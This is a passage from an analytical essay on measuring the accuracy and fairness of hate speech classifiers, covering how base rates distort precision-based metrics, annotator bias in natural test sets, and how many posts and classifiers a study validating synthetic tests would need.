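Tonneau and colleagues conclude that standard tests greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate speech in practice. This is true for a platform that deletes every post a classifier flags, because most of the deleted posts would be harmless. But the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% doesn't by itself show that classifiers handle real sentences worse than synthetic ones.

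### Which fairness metrics escape this effect

Fairness metrics that rely on precision can show a gap between groups even when a classifier has the same error rates for all of them. The next table shows this for one imaginary classifier on texts with four base rates of toxicity. The middle two are the rates for comments about gay and lesbian people and for comments about men in the forum data that Borkan and colleagues published.

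| Texts | Base rate | FPR | FNR | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 69% | 5% | 10% | 92% | 98% | 0.94 |
| Comments about gay and lesbian people | 28% | 5% | 10% | 94% | 88% | 0.89 |
| Comments about men | 15% | 5% | 10% | 94% | 76% | 0.82 |
| Random tweets | 0.7% | 5% | 10% | 95% | 11% | 0.20 |

An auditor who compared F1 scores would conclude that the classifier works better for gay and lesbian people than for men. False positive and false negative rates show no such gap, because each is calculated from texts with only one true label. Sums of differences between these rates, such as FPRD, are also unaffected as long as the rates stay the same.

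AUC escapes it too. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show this by writing AUC and average precision (AP) in a similar form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen hateful text, $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the share of harmless texts that score above $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of all texts that do. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \mathrm{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

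The base rate $\pi$ appears only in the second formula, both directly and through $F(t)$. Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are all AUCs, so a change in the proportion of hateful texts doesn't affect them if the texts of each label stay the same. It doesn't affect the average equality gap or the CTF gap for harmless texts either, because each uses texts of only one label.

Average precision also creates a fairness problem. Dividing by $F(t)$ gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring texts, which mostly concern groups with high base rates. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted a model's scores to improve either AUC or average precision. Improving AUC helped both groups about equally, but improving average precision helped the 5% group much more and, in one version of the simulation, made results worse for the 1% group.

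On four real datasets, including income and hospital records, the same bias appeared where base rates differed strongly, but results were mixed elsewhere. A team that picks a hate speech classifier by average precision could therefore end up with one that works less well for groups that people attack less often.

Even a metric that doesn't use the base rate becomes unreliable when hateful texts are very rare. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) calculated six fairness measures for each of the more than 553 million possible combinations of right and wrong decisions on 56 examples. The difference in true positive rates between groups was more sensitive to class imbalance than the difference in accuracy.

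In the most extreme case analysed, each group has one positive example, so the difference in true positive rates can only be −1, 0 or 1. The analysis treats every combination of outcomes as equally likely. Real classifiers don't produce them equally often, but small samples still cause this problem in practice. If a sample contains ten attacks on a group, catching one more raises the true positive rate for that group by ten percentage points.

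All of these metrics depend on the mix of sentences in the test set. A false positive rate does not change when a tester adds more hateful texts, but it does change when the harmless texts include more quotations. BPSN AUC also changes if the toxic background texts become easier or harder to recognise. Matching a synthetic set's base rate to a platform's would therefore correct precision only if the error rates were already right.

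### Newer models on real posts

HateDay tested two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, which did worse on the tweets than classifiers trained for the task. The comparison was unfair to the language models because their scores were too coarse to rank tweets finely. Each model labelled a tweet three times, and the tweet's score was the share of "hateful" labels, so only four scores were possible. Coarse scores matter most when only a few tweets in a thousand are hateful.

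The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, and measured precision and recall (the true positive rate) instead of average precision. The model found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only at very low precision. OpenAI has since released more capable models, so this result may understate what current ones can do. But when only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a model that catches 90% of them must wrongly flag fewer than 0.3% of harmless tweets for even half of its flags to be right.

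Other recent evaluations don't use representative samples. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 133 posts drawn from the most reposted English posts on the social network Bluesky. GPT-4o classified about 97.7% of them correctly but identified only one of the three hateful posts. Labelling every post harmless would have given the same accuracy. Three hateful posts are too few to estimate how much hate GPT-4o misses, but the result shows that when hate is rare, a detector can miss most of it and still have high accuracy.

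*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average across its benchmarks. Models built for moderation flagged fewer but sometimes missed more harmful text. The false positive rate on a real platform would probably be lower, because benchmarks often include harmless texts that resemble abuse, whereas most tweets don't resemble it. A benchmark can therefore overstate the false positive rate, even while its high share of harmful texts makes precision look better than it would be on the platform.

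HateDay measured detection, not fairness between groups. Its annotators named the target only of hateful tweets, so the labels alone don't give a false positive rate for each group, but they do show which attacks classifiers tend to miss. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if it fell outside the top 1% of scores. Attacks based on politics made up a larger share of the misses than of all hateful tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and attacks based on gender did in seven. Attacks based on religion made up a smaller share of the misses in ten samples, and attacks based on race did in eight.

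The gender result agrees in direction with that of Wang and Song, who used HateCheck templates and found that attacks on women were missed. But seven out of twelve is close to what chance would produce, and the two studies tested different classifiers.

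## What it would take to validate a synthetic test

To validate a synthetic test, researchers would have to show that its scores predict how classifiers treat the same groups in real posts. The published comparisons are too small to show this. Most cover three to five classifiers, and some rely on a few dozen posts about a group. When a synthetic test and a test on real posts disagree, the test on real posts may also be wrong.

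### Natural text as the standard

Natural test sets are labelled by people, who have their own biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to judge anti-Black language toxic and more likely to judge African American English toxic. A classifier trained on such labels can look fair on a test set labelled by people with similar biases, because its errors match theirs. Correctly labelled templates would reveal the bias, but a validation that compares them with the natural test set would treat the disagreement as a fault in the templates.

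A few wrong labels can create a large false gap between groups. Suppose a classifier correctly judges 1,000 posts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and 100 posts in each set are hateful. If annotators wrongly mark 3% of the harmless posts about B as hateful, they mislabel 27 posts. The classifier then appears to miss 27 of 127 attacks on B, or 21%, and none of the attacks on A.

Recruiting annotators from the groups concerned solves only part of the problem. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Labels from outsiders would therefore distort a comparison between groups. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that group members also disagree with one another, and that a simple vote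 hides this.

Statistical corrections help adjust for annotators who are strict about everything. The Measuring Hate Speech scale includes such a correction, and *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports nearly equal average scores from white and non-white annotators (0.07 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 2.3). But averages can be equal even when an annotator is strict about one group and lenient about another. Small panels also add noise. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, note that most Civil Comments texts had four or six raters, so one person's vote changes the share of "toxic" votes by 17 to 25 percentage points.

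The way researchers collect posts can also distort the standard. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of news about contraception, where articles that use the seemingly precise search term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views.

In an experiment on hate speech against religious groups, they also trained a classifier on 50 attacks on Muslims and 50 other comments, then used it to select more comments for people to label. The final classifier found only 2% of the attacks on other religions when the selected comments were those with the least certain predictions, compared with 55% when they were unlike the comments already labelled. The experiment concerned training data, but a test set that starts from a keyword list could omit the same attacks, so testing would not show that the classifier misses them.

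Testers also have to decide which group each post is about. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) compared automatic methods with the human identity labels in Civil Comments. Matching words against a long list of identity terms reached an F1 of 91.1%, and the best method reached 91.9%. Results were weakest for race and nationality, where a word such as "black" may only refer to a colour. Filters meant to remove such uses also removed real mentions of identity. Word matching can't find attacks that name no group, and classifiers may well miss those most often.

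Natural text with these defects can still be good enough for comparing classifiers, even if it isn't good enough for comparing groups. If bad labels raise every classifier's apparent gap for group B by about the same amount, B may look worse treated than it is, but the classifiers stay in the right order.

### How many posts a comparison needs

Suppose a classifier misses 18% of attacks on one group and 10% of attacks on another. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, at the usual 5% significance level, needs the following number of hateful posts about each group:

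$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.18 \cdot 0.82 + 0.10 \cdot 0.90\bigr]}{(0.18 - 0.10)^2} \approx 291.$$

Finding them in a random sample is expensive. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in HateDay, and a tenth of those attack the group in question, the tester has to label

$$\frac{291}{0.007 \times 0.1} \approx 416{,}000 \text{ posts}.$$

Labelling that many posts would take about 3,500 hours, with three annotators per post and ten seconds per judgement. The tester would need about a million posts under the stricter definition of hate speech, which gave a base rate of 0.29%. Detecting a gap half as large, 14% against 10%, would take about 1,030 hateful posts per group, or 1.5 million random posts at the original base rate.

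Each HateDay sample has 20,000 tweets, of which between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues report that 41% of the hate in the Indian sample was religious, mostly against Muslims, or about 176 tweets. Comparing these with the other 254 hateful tweets is enough to detect a difference between miss rates of 20% and 10%, but not a much smaller gap.

Datasets with a higher share of hate speech can also contain too few usable examples. Silcock and Löwe counted a comment as religious hate only if all annotators agreed that it targeted a religion. Of the roughly 39,500 comments in Measuring Hate Speech, 534 met this definition, and 231 of those were about Muslims.

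Wrongful flags take much less labeling to study. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 4% and 2% takes about 1,140 harmless posts per group. If one post in 200 mentions the group harmlessly, finding that many means searching about 230,000 posts, but a program can search for the group's name, and people need to label only the posts it finds. The tester then has to accept the errors that word matching introduces.

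Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, used a stricter calculation, with a bound that holds for samples of any size and the largest possible variance. Establishing a gap of five percentage points in accuracy between two equally common kinds of sentence then requires 11,903 labelled examples, and more if one kind is rarer. Synthetic sets can also be too small to meet this standard. WinoBias, which tests whether programs link pronouns to stereotyped occupations, has 3,160 sentences, enough to establish a gap only if it is at least 9.75 points.

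### Labelling fewer posts

Stratified sampling looks like a way to avoid labelling 416,000 posts. The tester uses a classifier to sort posts by score, labels a large share of the high-scoring ones and a small share of the rest, then weights each post to undo the imbalance. Let $q_i$ be the chance that the tester selected post $i$, $H_g$ the labelled attacks on group $g$, and $M_g$ those that the tested classifier missed. The estimate is

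$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in M_g} 1/q_i}{\sum_{i \in H_g} 1/q_i}.$$

A post with a one in 36 chance of selection counts as 36 posts. This weighting method requires every post to have a known chance of selection above zero. Silcock and Löwe point out that keyword searches violate this condition. Posts without a keyword have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

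Even a valid stratified sample may save little labeling when the aim is to count missed attacks. Tonneau and colleagues found that for most languages and countries, the top-scoring 10% of tweets contained 70% to 90% of the hate. Suppose a million posts include 700 attacks on a group, with 560 in the top tenth and 140 among the other 900,000 posts. The tester labels half of the top tenth and one in 36 of the rest, or 75,000 posts in all. The tester should find about 280 attacks in the top tenth but only about four in the rest.

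If the tested classifier misses exactly the 140 attacks in the lower part, its true miss rate is 20%. The estimate depends almost entirely on those four posts:

| Attacks found in the lower part | Estimated number there | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 11% |
| 4 | 144 | 20% |
| 6 | 216 | 28% |

The tester could easily find two or six instead of four by chance. Even with the best division of labels between the two parts, the tester would need about 407,000 stratified labels to match the precision of 416,000 random ones. Stratifying saves so little because the classifier used for sorting misses the same posts as the one being tested.

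If a better sorting method, such as a combination of several classifiers and user reports, put 98% of the attacks in the top tenth, about 136,000 labels would give the same precision for a classifier with the same miss rate. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) develops a related method for rare categories, in which a model's own predictions determine each example's chance of selection.

Label errors also matter more when hate is this rare. If annotators wrongly marked one in 5,000 harmless posts as an attack on the group, the lower part would contain 180 mislabeled posts alongside the 140 real attacks, and the classifier's apparent miss rate would rise from 20% to 36%. A random sample has the same problem.

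Another option is to have a language model label every post and people label a random sample. The tester then uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the model's totals. This correction is necessary because language models can label unreliably. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 of them on 5,000 Bangla texts and found widespread bias and strong sensitivity to the wording of the instructions. The method also requires every post to have a known chance of being selected for human labeling, so the scarcity of hate speech makes it expensive too.

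### How many classifiers a comparison needs

Enough posts make each classifier's score precise, but validating a test also takes enough classifiers. If synthetic and natural scores have a correlation of $r$ across $n$ classifiers, an approximate 95% interval comes from

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

after converting both ends back to correlations. For $r = 0.5$ and five classifiers, $z$ is 0.55 and the margin is 1.39, so the interval runs from −0.68 to 0.96. The synthetic test could be nearly perfect or worse than useless.

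| Classifiers | Interval for a correlation of 0.5 | Interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 53 | 0.27 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.88 |

Intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied the problem using real scores from more than 200 language models. The correlation between two chatbot rankings ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models they included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen and describes that as enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none.

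The choice of models matters as well as their number. Perlitz and colleagues found that results from different tests agree less when the models are similar in quality than when good and bad models are mixed. A buyer usually chooses among similar products, so a high correlation across a wide range of models would overstate how well the test could guide that choice. A validation study should report the correlation both across a wide range and among similar models.

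Noise in the natural scores also hides agreement. The earlier formula for the effect of template wording extends to both tests:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_S\, r_N},$$

where $r_S$ and $r_N$ are the reliabilities of the synthetic and natural scores. Suppose the natural set has 100 attacks on each of two groups and classifiers miss about 15% of them. Chance alone then gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about five points. If the classifiers' real gaps vary by the same amount, $r_N$ is 0.5, and even a perfect synthetic test would show a correlation of only 0.71.

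The true ceiling is somewhat higher, because all the classifiers are tested on the same posts and share part of the error. Still, noise could explain some of the weak agreement in published comparisons, including the forum results that Jin and colleagues defended by citing sample size. A tester can estimate $r_N$ by splitting the posts into random halves and comparing the classifiers' gaps on each.

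### The design of a validation study

A convincing study might test 30 classifiers from a dozen or more developers on the same groups in both the synthetic and real test sets. It would use false positive and false negative rates, since F1 changes with the share of hateful posts. Each classifier would keep the same threshold on both sets. The researchers would also publish the synthetic scores before collecting the real posts, so that they couldn't adjust the synthetic test to fit the results.

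The same data could then answer four separate questions:

- For the order of groups, the researchers correlate the two sets of error rates within each classifier. With only seven groups, a single correlation of 0.5 has an interval from −0.41 to 0.91, so they need many classifiers or many more groups.
- For the size of gaps, they fit the relationship on 20 classifiers, use it to predict the natural gaps of the other ten, and report the average error in percentage points.
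- For the ranking of products, they correlate the gaps across all 30 classifiers. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so the interval has to treat each family as a unit.
- For debiasing, they test each classifier before and after a change and count how often the synthetic test gets the direction right.

Guessing would predict the direction of at least eight of ten changes in fairness correctly 5.5% of the time, so a synthetic test needs nine correct to meet the usual 5% significance level. Even nine may mean little if nearly all the changes are improvements, because a rule that always predicted improvement could do as well. That rule would have scored four out of four on Jin and colleagues' direct comparisons, which all improved on both templates and forum posts. The study therefore has to include changes that make classifiers less fair, such as removing harmless comments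 about a group from the training data.

Overall accuracy can also create a misleading correlation. Weak classifiers often have large gaps on every test, simply because they make more mistakes. Let $r_{SN}$ be the correlation between synthetic and natural gaps, and $r_{SA}$ and $r_{NA}$ their correlations with the overall error rate. The correlation that remains among equally accurate classifiers is

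$$r_{SN \cdot A} = \frac{r_{SN} - r_{SA}\,r_{NA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{NA}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{SN}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22. A buyer who already knew the overall error rate would then learn little from the fairness test.

### Checks borrowed from psychological testing

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies methods from psychology to bias in language technology. It distinguishes reliability, which is how free a measure is of random error, from construct validity, which is whether it measures what it should. A template test whose results change with the wording lacks reliability.

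Researchers can break validity into parts and check each one separately. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with others it should agree with, such as measures of harm in actual use. Divergent validity means that it doesn't merely track something else, such as a model's general ability. Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant forms of bias and nothing irrelevant. Predictive validity is similar to convergent validity, except that the measure should agree with an outcome that comes after the test.

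One suggested check needs no natural posts. Researchers can train several classifiers to have different, known degrees of bias and see whether the test ranks them correctly. This takes some computing time. A test that fails this check is unlikely to work on real products, but one that passes may detect only the artificial bias that the researchers put in.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a large-scale example of such checks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, and computed rank correlations among the rest. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender scores from different benchmarks, which suggests that a benchmark's design affected the rankings more than the demographic group in question.

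The same check would work for hate speech classifiers. Researchers could measure the gaps for women and for Muslims on both templates and real posts. If the template gap for women agreed more closely with the template gap for Muslims than with the gap for women on real posts, the template scores would mostly reflect how a classifier handles templates.

The study by Desai and colleagues took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is modest compared with collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels. They also released their data so that others can compare a new benchmark with the old ones. However, agreement among benchmarks doesn't show that any of them predicts errors on a platform. Van der Wal and colleagues note that bias research has no "gold standard" measure, and that a flawed standard undermines any test validated with it.

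A test's content is easier to check. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections for test items relevant to a described use, typically in about five seconds. A similar tool could show that a hate speech test has no sarcastic attacks or no quoted abuse, but not how often people post such things.

### The cost of better natural data

Human identity labels on real comments, as in Civil Comments, let researchers compare groups without relying on word lists. In Klu and Sethi's experiments, annotators needed 2,623 judgements to agree on the identities in 337 comments, or about 60 hours of work at a typical 82.5 seconds per judgement. When a program suggested the identity terms, the total fell to about 25 hours and agreement rose sharply, though annotators may have agreed because they copied the same suggestions. At these speeds, labelling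 the 1,140 harmless comments needed for one group would take between 85 and 200 hours. Identity labels don't correct biased toxicity labels or make the comments representative.

Representative samples correct the mix of posts, but at the cost worked out above, and each covers only one place and time. HateDay also had to infer users' countries from their profiles, and Twitter could have removed some posts before they were collected, ten minutes after posting.

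Platforms could supply much of what is missing. Tonneau and colleagues point out that companies keep their own classifiers private and that their transparency reports omit detailed performance figures or present them misleadingly. Platforms also hold the conversations around ambiguous replies, as well as user reports that would help find attacks classifiers miss. Access would cost researchers little, but it requires the company's cooperation and protection for users' privacy. A test validated on one platform would still need to be validated on others.

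Platforms also know how many people saw each post. In a random sample, a missed attack that ten people saw counts as much as one that 100,000 saw. With view counts, researchers could weight each error by its audience and test whether synthetic scores predict how much hate people see, in addition to how many hateful posts a classifier misses.
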